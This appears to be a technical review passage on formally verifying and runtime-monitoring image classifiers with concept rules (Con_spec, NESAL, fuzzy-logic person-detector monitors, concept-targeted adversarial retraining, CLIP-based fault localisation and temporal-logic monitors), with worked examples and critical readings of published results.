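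Whether a formula is true depends on the classifier f, the input x and the concept map, which the paper calls rep. A classifier satisfies a specification e on an input region B, written (f, rep, B) ⊨ e, if e is true for every x in B. Any function from inputs to numbers can be a concept map, including one based on a direction in CLIP's embedding space or another neural network. The definition doesn't require the map to represent its concept accurately.

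### From the whole network to its last layer

Con_spec becomes practical through a theorem that removes most of the network from the problem. Let w be the embedding that f's encoder produces from x and passes to the head. Suppose that the concept map also works from w, as it does when an affine map connects the network to CLIP. Let W be the set of embeddings that the encoder produces for the inputs in B, and let rep′ be the concept map applied directly to embeddings. Then

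(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if and only if (head, rep′, W) ⊨ e

The predicted class and the strength of each concept depend on x only through w. Both basic predicates therefore have the same truth value whether they are computed from x or from w, and "not", "and" and "or" preserve this agreement. Every member of W comes from some x in B, so a formula that is true throughout one set is true throughout the other.

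In the case study below, the verifier has to analyze only the head, which has 5,130 parameters, rather than the whole classifier, which has about 11 million. The affine map also removes the need to analyze CLIP's image encoder, which would otherwise be part of the definition of each concept.

However, the theorem assumes that W is known, and nobody can compute exactly which embeddings a large encoder produces for a realistic set of images. Engineers instead choose a box in embedding space, with a lower and an upper limit for each number in the embedding. A proof for the box covers every image whose embedding falls inside it, but a counterexample may be a point that no image produces.

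### Why the problem becomes linear

To check "truck implies wheels stronger than ears", the solver searches for an embedding w that breaks the rule. Such a w has to meet three conditions:

- It lies in the box, so l_i ≤ w_i ≤ u_i for every coordinate i.
- The head's score for "truck" is at least as high as its score for every other class.
- "Ears" is at least as strong as "wheels".

The box consists of linear inequalities. The condition on the scores is also linear if the head is a single linear layer. The comparison of concepts looks harder because it uses cosine similarity. If z = Mw + d is the embedding after mapping into CLIP's space, and h and e are the vectors for "wheels" and "ears", the condition is

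(z · e) / (‖z‖ ‖e‖) ≥ (z · h) / (‖z‖ ‖h‖)

The length ‖z‖ is not linear in w, but it is positive and appears on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels. The lengths of e and h are constants, so the remaining inequality is linear in z and therefore in w. The whole search is now a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables.

The solver can also find the worst violation by maximising ε, the amount by which "ears" exceeds "wheels". Because ‖z‖ has cancelled, ε grows with the length of the embedding and is not a difference between two cosine similarities.

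The cancellation works only for comparisons. A threshold such as "the similarity to 'cone' exceeds 0.4", which the rover example uses, leaves ‖z‖ on one side, so the constraint is no longer linear. A head with several layers would also require a more powerful solver that can handle the case-splitting ReLU units cause.

### A proof in two dimensions

A network with a two-number embedding (w₁, w₂) is small enough to check by hand. Both numbers lie between 0.1 and 1, so the region is the box [0.1, 1]². The head outputs "truck" when w₁ ≥ w₂. The embedding needs no mapping and all concept vectors have length 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple. "Wheels" is the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "ears" is (0, 1).

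The strength of "wheels" is 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ and the strength of "ears" is w₂, so the difference is 0.8w₁ − 0.4w₂. When the network answers "truck", w₂ is at most w₁, so the difference is at least 0.8w₁ − 0.4w₁ = 0.4w₁. Since w₁ is at least 0.1, the difference is at least 0.04. This proves the rule for all of the infinitely many embeddings in the box where the network answers "truck".

Suppose instead that "ears" has the direction (0.96, 0.28), perhaps because someone wrote different captions for it. The difference becomes −0.16w₁ + 0.32w₂, which is negative whenever w₂ is less than half of w₁. The worst case is the point (1, 0.1), where the network outputs "truck" but "wheels" scores 0.86 and "ears" scores 0.988, so the rule fails by 0.128.

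The network's weights and answers are the same as before, but the rule that was proved with the old direction has a counterexample with the new one. Changing the region can reverse the result again. In the smaller box [0.6, 1]², w₂ is always more than half of w₁, so the rule holds even with the new direction.

| Direction of "ears" | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | [0.1, 1]² | Proved, with a margin of at least 0.04 |
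| (0.96, 0.28) | [0.1, 1]² | Fails by up to 0.128 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | [0.6, 1]² | Proved, with a margin of at least 0.032 |

A Con_spec proof is therefore relative to a concept map. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict verification to concepts that CLIP represents well. An assessor who receives such a proof also needs the map, the region and the reasons for choosing them.

### The study on RIVAL10

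Mangal and colleagues tried the method on ResNet18 and on CLIP itself. They used RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as "wheels", "hairy" and "metallic". ResNet18 classified 96.7% of the test images correctly, and CLIP 98.8%. Both networks have embeddings of 512 numbers.

The team derived the specifications from the attribute labels. If more than 70% of the training images in a class had an attribute, the team treated that attribute as relevant to the class. It then paired every relevant attribute with every irrelevant one. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 predicates such as "wheels > wings". The ten classes together gave 522 predicates. In a real project, domain experts would write them.

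The team then measured how often each predicate held on real images, reasoning that a good concept map should satisfy nearly all of them. They kept only predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images for formal verification, which left 37 specifications for trucks and 32 for cars in the CLIP experiment.

The team interprets a low score as a sign that the concept map is poor. But since the concepts come from ResNet18's embedding, a low score could also mean that ResNet18 represents trucks badly, which is a problem verification should expose. Discarding the predicate hides the problem in either case. The affine map, which had an R² of 0.786 on test images, is not accurate enough to settle which explanation applies.

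For ResNet18, the team defined the box for each class in three ways:

- from the smallest and largest value of each embedding coordinate over all images that the network assigned to the class
- in the same way, but only over images that it classified correctly
- as several smaller boxes, one for each group of images that produced the same pattern of neuron activity (11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars)

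The off-the-shelf solver SCIP handled each specification in a few seconds at most, but the rules failed in the larger boxes. The violations differed in size. For trucks, "wheels > coloured eyes" was violated by much more than "rectangular > patterned". The violations shrank when the team used only correctly classified images. The smallest boxes did better still, though which rules held varied from box to box. Every rule held in three of these boxes, but each of the three contained only one embedding. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions and compare the proofs to local robustness proofs.

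They take the smaller violations as a sign that the network is more likely to follow the rules where it classifies correctly. But the box around the correctly classified images lies inside the box around all images assigned to the class, and the worst violation in a box is always at least as large as the worst violation in any part of it. Restricting the check to correctly classified images therefore cannot increase the worst violation for any network.

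The large boxes fail partly because a box allows each coordinate to take any value in its range, regardless of the others. If two coordinates always rise and fall together in real images, the box still contains points where one is high and the other low. A box with 512 coordinates has about 10^154 corners, whereas the training set has roughly 2,100 images per class. The solver searches the whole box for the worst point, so it tends to find combinations of values that no photograph produces. Mangal and colleagues found that many violations came from such noise.

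The CLIP experiment had the same problem. For each class, the team built boxes by letting each coordinate vary by 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations around its mean. The solver found a counterexample to every specification, even in the smallest boxes. The largest violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest.

To check that the boxes were in a sensible place, the team used an image generator to turn the mean embedding for "car" into pictures, which had recognisable features of cars. This is some evidence about the centre of the box, but the counterexamples lie away from the centre. Even the largest box may miss most real images. If the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, only about one image in 20 billion would be within 2 standard deviations of the mean on all 512. Real coordinates are correlated, which raises the share, but a box can still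 include a lot of noise and leave out relevant real images.

All the reported specifications have the form "if the network predicts 'truck', then wheels are stronger than ears". They test whether plausible concepts accompany the prediction. A safety requirement usually goes from the concept to the required action, as in "if there is a stop sign, then brake". Mangal and colleagues explain that a solver can also handle rules in this direction, such as "if the image has ears, then the prediction is not 'truck'", but they report no results for them.

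### Specification networks and NESAL

In the stop-sign rule, the detector g is what Xie and colleagues call a specification network, and f is the driving network. NESAL, short for Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language, gives such rules a precise form borrowed from Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for reasoning about computer programs. A property has a precondition on the inputs, a list of network computations and a postcondition on the results. The stop-sign rule is

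{x₁ = x₂}
y₁ ← f(x₁) and y₂ ← g(x₂)
{if y₂ = "yes", then y₁ = "decelerate"}

The precondition requires both networks to receive the same image as input. A property can involve any number of networks and can use the same network more than once, so the format can also express ordinary local robustness.

The method translates all of this into one formula for a constraint solver. Each unit in each network gets a variable and an equation that sets it to the unit's output, calculated from the variables of the previous layer. The formula joins all the equations for f and g with "and", then adds the precondition and the negation of the postcondition. Any solution spells out an image on which g detects a stop sign and f does not slow down. If there is no solution, the property holds. (The printed theorem has "satisfiable" where the argument requires "unsatisfiable".)

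The solver treats f and g as parts of one larger network, so Xie and colleagues could build their tool on Marabou, an existing constraint-based verifier. They extended its input language to accept several networks and added code to track which network each variable belonged to, but left its core largely unchanged. However, the verifier has to analyze every layer of both networks, whereas Con_spec examines only the head.

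Specification networks can also narrow the input region. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs images like those in its training data well and others badly. A NESAL rule can therefore be restricted to images that the autoencoder reconstructs with an error below some limit. This replaces the box with a learned description of normal images.

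### Results on traffic signs and digits

The experiments used handwritten digits and ten classes of German traffic signs. For each dataset, the team checked three properties, repeating every check with five sets of networks. This produced 2,200 tasks.

| Property | Tasks per dataset | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If g detects class c, then f answers c | 50 | Refuted, apart from one timeout | Proved |
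| If the autoencoder recognises the image as normal and f answers c, then f is confident | 1,000 | Refuted | Refuted |
| f and g give nearly the same scores | 50 | Refuted | Refuted |

The tool almost always reached an answer within its 30-minute limit on an ordinary laptop. Most of the answers were counterexamples, because Xie and colleagues did not train the networks to satisfy the properties.

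The networks were tiny. For the proved property, f had 36 hidden units and g had 15, and the traffic-sign images were 16 by 16 pixels. The team stresses that the experiments were meant to show that the approach works with existing tools, not to test how far it scales.

The 50 proofs for traffic signs are surprisingly strong. The precondition was "true", so they cover every input of that size, including pure noise. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution of the images is responsible. Another possible explanation is that g, with so few units, rarely or never outputs "yes", which would make the rule trivially true. Reporting alongside each proof how often g recognises real signs could rule this out.

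The autoencoder made the counterexamples more useful. When the team removed it from the confidence property for digits, the solver returned images that mostly looked like random noise, and none resembled the dataset. With the autoencoder, the counterexamples shown in the paper look like digits, so a developer could learn something from them. But the autoencoder is also a trained network, and if it reconstructs an unusual but real image badly, the property no longer applies to that image.

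### When both networks make the same mistake

By the contrapositive, a proof of the stop-sign rule would guarantee that if f fails to slow down for an image in the region, g did not output "yes" for that image. So whenever f misses a real stop sign in the region, g misses it too, and f's miss rate on these signs cannot be higher than g's. For example, if g misses one in 1,000, f misses at most that many.

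This bound holds even if the two networks' errors are not independent. A successful proof implies that they are dependent unless f never misses a sign, because g must also miss every sign that f misses. Training g on different data, as Xie and colleagues advise, makes a proof harder to obtain because g will detect some signs that f misses, and the verifier will return them as counterexamples. These are the faults that a safety engineer wants to find. If f and g were trained on the same photographs and both miss snow-covered signs, the proof may succeed even though the vehicle will not stop at those signs.

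A team could estimate f's miss rate by testing f directly, so the bound is most useful when there is better evidence about g than about f. An inspection body might test one detector g on a large private collection of images and use it to check many manufacturers' networks. With a proof for each network f, the evidence about g would then apply to f too. The proof would also cover all the small variations of an image for which g outputs "yes", more than any test set can contain.

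False alarms cause the opposite problem. If g mistakes a red poster for a stop sign, the rule requires the driving network f to brake for the poster. If f correctly ignores the poster, it violates the specification, so someone has to examine each counterexample to decide which network is wrong.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, warn that verification loses its value when a concept such as "pedestrian" does not have its intended meaning. One way to avoid this risk is to build the specification network by hand instead of training it. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, construct small networks that represent a requirement exactly. For example, the larger of two numbers a and b equals max(0, a − b) + b, which a single ReLU unit and some addition can compute. Such pieces can express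 rules that compare several runs of a network, such as the rule that an estimated braking distance must never fall when speed rises. These specifications avoid the errors that a trained detector can learn, but they work only for requirements that someone can write as mathematics, so the original difficulty with stop signs remains.

### What has followed by 2026

Some of the progress has been in the languages that connect users to verifiers. *Vehicle* (2024) describes a tool that lets users write a specification once, in terms of meaningful quantities such as a car's position on the road, and translates it for both training and verification. This helps when a formula can define the conversion between those quantities and the network's numerical inputs and outputs, but the tool does not supply a definition of a pedestrian in pixels.

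Xie and colleagues had to modify Marabou because its standard version did not support queries about several networks. VNN-LIB, the common format for verification queries, also allowed only one network per query, a limit that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists among the format's weaknesses. Developers worked around it by merging networks into a single file, so the file they verified was different from the files they deployed. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) present a new version that removes this limit. A query can now name several networks, which covers the stop-sign rule, and can refer to values in hidden layers, which a Con_spec comparison needs.

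VNN-LIB 2.0 also requires users to specify the type of numbers in a query. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, although the deployed network rounds every result. Users can still request such an analysis, but they must mark the query "real" and accept that rounding may make the answer wrong. Rounding matters most for rules that hold by only a small margin.

Other work has extended verification to systems that reason with probabilities. NESAL and Con_spec treat a concept comparison or a detector's answer as true or false, whereas many neuro-symbolic systems pass a probability for each concept to a logical formula. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, show how to bound the result. Their example is the rule "if there is a red light or a car in front, then brake". Let r, c and b be the probabilities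 of a red light, a car in front and braking. Treating these as independent, the rule holds with probability

b + (1 − b)(1 − r)(1 − c)

For r = 0.6, c = 0.8 and b = 0.7, this is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. If small changes to the image can move each probability by up to 0.1 in either direction, the lowest possible result is 0.612, at b = 0.6, r = 0.7 and c = 0.9. This is still above 0.5, the threshold that Manginas and colleagues use, so the system passes for this image.

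The extreme values occur where every probability is at one end of its range. With n concepts, there can be 2^n such combinations to check, and evaluating the formula for each one can take a lot of computation. Manginas and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard, a class even harder than NP-hard. They instead compile the formula once into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, attach it to the network, and compute approximate bounds through the whole system. In the example, this method treats the two occurrences of b as unrelated and gives a valid but slightly conservative lower bound of 0.606 instead of 0.612.

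On sums of five handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, the approximation certified 76.7% of cases, only slightly below the 78.3% certified by a method that handled the logic exactly. With changes of up to 0.01, the exact method did not complete any five-digit cases in 72 hours. Marabou could not process the combined system, and it needed an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit network alone.

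Manginas and colleagues also tested the braking rule on dashcam images, using one six-layer network to detect red lights and cars and another to choose between braking and accelerating. This test resembles the stop-sign example that motivated NESAL, with real photographs of 240 by 320 pixels instead of 16 by 16. Each check took less than a tenth of a second.

| Largest change per pixel | Images certified |
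|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

The speed is impressive, but the guarantees cover very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, every change in the table is smaller than one brightness step of an ordinary digital image, which is about 0.004. The failures do not prove that the networks break the rule, since the bounds may be too loose. Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter bounding methods and training that makes networks easier to verify.

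The braking rule also has a weakness common to every implication with a detected concept in its "if" part. When a change to the image hides a red light from the detector, r falls and the probability that the rule holds rises, so a missed red light counts in the system's favour in the certificate.

Concept-based research that began with Con_spec has moved partly from proof towards finding faults. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose attacking a network's concept rules instead of only its outputs, and using the violations to make the network more robust. Zheng and colleagues, including Daniel Neider, one of the creators of NESAL, now describe neuro-symbolic verification as one of several mechanisms for checking the boundary between neural and symbolic components. They consider complete verification of realistic systems still infeasible, and recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when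 its assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too high. In the stop-sign example, the detector could then report "unknown", and the specification could require the vehicle to slow down in that case as well.

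## What can concept rules find in testing and in operation?

Even when no solver can prove a concept rule over a useful region, a program can check the rule on one image at a time. The result covers only that image, but the check takes little computation and needs no labels. For example, if a network detects an arm but no person, the two results contradict each other even if the image is unlabelled. Engineers can use such contradictions to find faults before release and to raise an alarm in operation.

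### Arms without people

*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) applies concept rules to detectors that draw boxes around people and give each box a confidence score. The most dangerous error is missing a person, which may leave no box for a monitor to examine. The paper therefore checks the rule that body parts belong to a person, meaning that every pixel showing a body part should lie on or close to a detected person.

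The detectors had no output for body parts, so the team read these from the hidden layers. The layers it used represent an image as a coarse grid with one vector per cell. A small linear model scores every cell for a concept such as "arm", and the program enlarges the grid of scores to image size. This produces a concept mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The team fitted masks for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles without changing the detectors. For "person", the team gave each pixel inside a box that box's confidence score.

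These scores can serve as truth values only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the pixels scored 0.9 for "arm" show an arm. The team corrected the masks with a Laplace approximation, which estimates how uncertain the fitted weights are and adjusts the scores accordingly.

Consider a pixel with 0.9 for "arm" and 0.2 for "person". Ordinary logic with a cut-off at 0.5 makes the first true and the second false, so the rule fails. It would fail in the same way at 0.51 and 0.49, where the conflict is tiny. Fuzzy logic keeps the degrees. The team read "if a, then b" as "not a, or b", which has three standard fuzzy versions:

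| Version | Formula | Truth of the rule | Alarm value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gödel | max(1 − a, b) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product | 1 − a + ab | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The alarm value is 1 minus the truth of the rule. Another common definition of implication, based on the ratio b/a, can give high alarms on background pixels, where the network detects almost nothing. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.001, the ratio is 0.05 and the alarm is 0.95, while the product formula in the table gives an alarm of 0.02. Schwalbe and colleagues found that ratio-based implications caused many false alarms and chose the "not a, or b" form.

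To score a whole image, the monitor averages the alarm values in every window of 33 by 33 pixels, roughly the height of a head in these photographs, and takes the highest average. This stops isolated noisy pixels from triggering an alarm.

### How many missed people the rule revealed

The team tested two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, on everyday photographs from the MS COCO collection. The concept masks overlapped poorly with the labelled regions, scoring from 0.059 for ankles in EfficientDet to 0.424 for eyes in Mask R-CNN, where 1 is a perfect match.

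The table compares the best result from ordinary logic with the best from fuzzy logic. AUC is the probability that a faulty image or pixel receives a higher alarm value than a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of faults that trigger an alarm).

| Measure | Mask R-CNN: ordinary / fuzzy | EfficientDet: ordinary / fuzzy |
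|---|---|---|
| AUC for pixels | 0.830 / 0.834 | 0.843 / 0.847 |
| AUC for images | 0.620 / 0.632 | 0.676 / 0.696 |
| F1 for images, best threshold | 0.458 / 0.466 | 0.749 / 0.755 |
| F1 for images, threshold 0.5 | 0.146 / 0.295 | 0.421 / 0.592 |

Fuzzy logic helps considerably when nobody has the data to tune the alarm threshold, but adds very little once someone has tuned it.

For EfficientDet, Schwalbe and colleagues highlight a setting that catches at least 98% of faulty images with a precision of at least 60%. This is probably little better than a permanent alarm, which would catch every faulty image with a precision equal to the share of images that are faulty. The paper also reports a score that weights recall heavily, and it is 0.993 for every version of the EfficientDet monitor. A permanent alarm would get the same score if about 58% of the images were faulty. A stricter threshold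 is more informative because at least 95% of its alarms are correct, although it catches only about a tenth of the faulty images.

The rule may be more valuable for choosing images for people to inspect. In the worst violations, the team found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. When an obstacle split a person into separate visible parts, Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small. It also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. A developer can respond by adding suitable training images.

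The team also tried the reverse rule, that every detected person should have a body part, to find detections of people who were not there. These errors were rare, at 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's predictions and 0.03% of EfficientDet's, and the rule's best F1 scores for finding them were only about 0.25 and 0.12.

All of these checks depend on the detector's internal responses. If none of its layers responds to a person in dark clothing at night, the checks have no evidence of an arm and cannot flag the missing bounding box.

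### What later monitors used instead

In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023) applied nearly the same rule but trained a separate detector for eight body parts. They compared this monitor with the obvious alternative, a second person detector, on 11,691 photographs. The table shows how many images with a missed person each monitor flagged, with false alarms in brackets.

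| Main detector | Images with a missed person | Second person detector | Body-part detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 3,885 | 373 (55) | 1,698 (495) |
| YOLOX | 3,221 | 646 (110) | 1,283 (228) |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3,903 | 132 (20) | 1,651 (440) |

The body-part detector found two to twelve times as many of these images, and at least 77% of its alarms were correct. A likely reason is that two networks trained to find whole people fail on the same pictures, such as those where only a leg is visible. But independence cannot be the whole explanation, because a single network trained on both people and body parts did even better, catching 1,982 of 3,834 such images in the FCOS version with 355 false alarms. Joint training also reduced the number of images with a falsely detected person, by almost half for YOLOX. However, the body-part rule was weak at flagging false detections in every version.

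The price is labelling. Schwaiger and colleagues needed 13,483 training images with marked body parts, whereas concept masks need far fewer labels.

Other monitors apply fuzzy logic to different evidence. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) describes FuzzOD, a monitor for automated valet parking. FuzzOD compares the detector's output with estimates of depth and motion and converts any disagreement into a risk level. Because the detector's training data contained no animals, it usually failed to recognise one that the team placed in the scene, but FuzzOD raised the risk level and another component stopped the car. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns fuzzy rules from data, in a form that people can read and check.

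Many current monitors use no named concepts. *TRIM* (2026), a monitor for detectors that work on laser scans, tracks statistics of the network's internal values over time. This avoids bad concept masks, but an engineer cannot trace an alarm to a sentence in the requirements.

### Searching for inputs that break a rule

A monitor detects violations when they occur, whereas an attack searches for them by changing an image slightly. Ordinary attacks try to change the model's final answer, for example so that it no longer includes "stop sign". In their 2025 position paper, Dankworth and Schwalbe proposed targeting a concept rule φ instead. Given an image x that satisfies φ, the attack searches for the smallest change ε such that x + ε violates φ.

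For the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign", an ordinary attack succeeds if the network no longer outputs "stop sign". This may happen because the network no longer detects red, in which case its output is wrong but consistent with the rule. The concept attack succeeds only if the network still detects red and octagonal but does not output "stop sign".

Their theorem on the search space follows directly. Write α for the "if" part and l for the correct label. Then

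{outputs with α true and l false} ⊆ {outputs with l false}

because adding a condition can never enlarge a set. The theorem does not show that the search is faster, and a smaller target may well be harder to hit.

The rule "not octagonal implies not a stop sign" can expose an attack that leaves the answer "stop sign" in place but makes the octagon disappear from the network's concepts. The altered image would not count as a success for an ordinary attack, because the answer is still correct. But the fault may lie in the classifier that reads "octagonal" rather than in the network. Dankworth and Schwalbe expected concepts to be easier to attack than the logic that connects them.

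In 2025 the practical benefits were still hypotheses, namely that rule-breaking inputs would be rarer in practice as well as in theory, and that they would be especially useful for retraining. In 2026 Dankworth and Schwalbe, with two co-authors, published the first tests, on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They read concepts with linear classifiers trained on artificial signs that combined shapes, colours and symbols at random. For example, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign prevents the classifier for "octagonal" from relying on the word "STOP".

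The attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that brings the attack closest to its goal. Fuzzy logic lets PGD target rules because it makes a rule's truth change gradually with the pixels. The team retrained each network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. As a control, it also reversed the attack, searching for changes that made the network obey the rules more closely.

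In the most interesting experiment, the team planted a shortcut by pasting a small rectangle into every training image, with a different colour for each class of sign. A network could then learn the colours and ignore the signs. The table gives F1 scores on the original data.

| Network | Before retraining | Ordinary attack | Rule-breaking attack | Backwards control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
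| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Dankworth and Schwalbe conclude that rule-breaking inputs are better than the ordinary attack at removing shortcuts, but the advantage is at most 2 points. Retraining of any kind accounts for nearly all of the recovery. Even the backwards control raised the transformer's score from 0.132 to 0.925.

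Retraining networks on rule-breaking inputs made them far more robust to later PGD attacks, but usually less robust than retraining on ordinary attacks did. The transformer trained with the coloured rectangles had an F1 score under attack of 0.676 after retraining on rule-breaking inputs and 0.885 after retraining on ordinary attacks. The ordinary method is therefore the better choice for an engineer who mainly worries about attacks on the final answer.

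Another experiment tested the idea on a small language model that classifies C functions as vulnerable or safe. The rule linked an unsafe memory operation and a missing safeguard, such as a bounds check, to the answer "vulnerable". The attack renamed variables or inserted dead code, which leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. On average, 27,032 of the altered programs flipped the model's answer and only 2,536 flipped the truth value of the rule, which supports the hypothesis that rule-breaking inputs are rarer. Retraining on programs that flipped the answer lowered the F1 score from 0.569 to 0.423, while retraining on the same number of programs that flipped the rule raised it to 0.587. The increase is well within the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that rule-based retraining did no harm.

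The share of rules that a network satisfies turned out to be a misleading measure, because a network that relied on the coloured rectangles could score well by never detecting the concepts in the rules' "if" parts. Dankworth and Schwalbe therefore did not use rule compliance as a main measure of success.

The classifiers that detect the concepts recognised colours and shapes almost perfectly at first but were poor at symbols, with average F1 scores between 0.22 and 0.65. Retraining the network while keeping the classifiers fixed made some of them useless. In VGG-16, the score for the "STOP" symbol fell from 0.904 to 0.018 after retraining on rule-breaking inputs, and to 0.011 after retraining on ordinary attacks. A monitor that used the old classifier would almost never detect the symbol, and its rules about that symbol would almost never fail.

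### Locating a fault in the encoder or the head

Once a test has exposed an error, a developer needs to know which part of the network to repair. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to separate faults in the encoder from faults in the head. An affine map converts the network's embeddings into CLIP's embedding space. The experiments used ResNet18 on RIVAL10, the same network and photographs as in the Con_spec experiments.

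CLIP classifies an image by finding the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's. The method runs this classification twice, on CLIP's own embedding of the image and on the mapped embedding from ResNet18. If CLIP gets the class right from its own embedding but wrong from the mapped one, the encoder has probably lost the information needed to identify the class. If CLIP gets it right from both, the encoder kept that information and the head misused it. In one case, ResNet18 labelled a ship "dog" although CLIP still classified the mapped embedding as a ship, which suggests that the error came from the head.

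ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. The method attributed 61 of those 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. To check the method, the team randomised some of the network's weights. When the randomised weights were spread through the encoder, the method attributed 91% of the errors to the encoder, and when they were in the head, it attributed 98% to the head. But when the team randomised weights in only one late block of the encoder, the method wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the head. It can distinguish large faults, but a developer shouldn't rely on it for subtle ones.

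A semantic heatmap then suggests which concepts are involved. It is a grid with the 18 concepts along both sides, and each cell gives the share of images in which one concept is stronger than the other. Subtracting the heatmap for misclassified trucks from the one for correctly classified trucks shows which comparisons changed. For encoder errors, comparisons such as "wheels > wings" and "text > horns" changed by 0.25 to 0.45, which suggests that the encoder had trouble with wheels and text. This pattern comes from only eight images, so it can guide further tests but doesn't establish the cause of the errors.

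Hu and colleagues also used heatmaps as a runtime monitor. For each class, they prepared one heatmap from correct classifications and another from faulty ones. The monitor flags a new image if the image's pattern of comparisons overlaps more with the second heatmap than with the first.

| Type of fault | Faulty images flagged | Sound images left alone |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, limit on each pixel | 67.8% | 79.2% |
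| FGSM attack | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| FAB attack | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| PGD attack, limit on the total change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary misclassification | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The low figure for the second PGD attack is harmless because ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of those images correctly. The results for the other attacks are useful, but the team built each faulty heatmap from examples of the attack being tested, so the results do not show how the monitor would perform on a new attack.

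The monitor does poorly on ordinary misclassifications, with a reported total detection rate of 16.3%, even though the paper's introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80% for both kinds of error. The total is hard to reconcile with the results for individual classes, which range from 50% to 100% and are based on about four misclassified images per class. If the total is right, the monitor would catch about 5 of the 33 errors in every 1,000 images and raise about 47 false alarms.

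Running CLIP alongside the network would be much more effective. CLIP gave a different and correct answer for 145 of the 163 misclassified images, or 89%. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too demanding to run during operation, whereas their monitor needs only the affine map and the stored heatmaps. This is a good reason to prefer their monitor on a small drone, but a weaker one in a car with a powerful computer.

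### From an English requirement to a monitor

The rules so far concern single images, but many requirements are about sequences of events. The toolchain of Mavridou and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center handles such requirements. REACT turns requirements written in English into formulas, and SemaLens evaluates the formulas on images. In their example, a rover following a path must keep going and eventually reach a traffic cone.

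REACT asks a language model for several versions of the requirement in a restricted form of English that permits only one reading each. Formal analysis finds situations in which the versions disagree, such as a rover that leaves the path before reaching the cone. An engineer accepts or rejects each situation until one version remains. This step is sensible because it leaves the decision about meaning with a person, who does not have to read logic to make it. Another tool then translates the chosen version into linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The core of the rover requirement is

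always (on_path ⇒ eventually cone_encounter)

SemaLens converts the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as images arrive. Two states are enough for this formula. The automaton starts in the state "nothing outstanding". It moves to "cone outstanding" when the rover is on the path without a cone in view, and returns when the cone appears. The requirement holds for the images so far if the automaton is in the "nothing outstanding" state.

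CLIP supplies the two predicates, with a similarity threshold of 0.4. If the rover is on the path in three successive images and the similarity scores for the cone are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.43, the monitor returns "false", "false" and "true".

When this monitor returns "false", the rover may still succeed, because the cone may appear in the next image. The word "eventually" sets no deadline, so a rover stuck behind a rock never conclusively violates the requirement while it is running. A useful alarm needs a time limit, such as two minutes to reach the cone. The predicates can also fail, for example when an orange bucket scores 0.41 for "cone" and the monitor reports success.

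Mavridou and colleagues have not measured how often their monitor is right. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar monitor whose predicates use reference images instead of captions. The predicate "the gripper holds the object" is true when the embedding of the current camera image lies within a distance ε of the embedding of a reference image.

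They also choose ε from data. In the more cautious of their two methods, engineers record n runs and note the largest distance in each run at which the condition was true. They set ε to the k-th smallest of these distances, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 runs and α = 0.1, k is 90, and there is at least a 90% chance that the predicate detects every true occurrence of the condition in a new run. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, so it no longer holds when the lighting or the camera changes.

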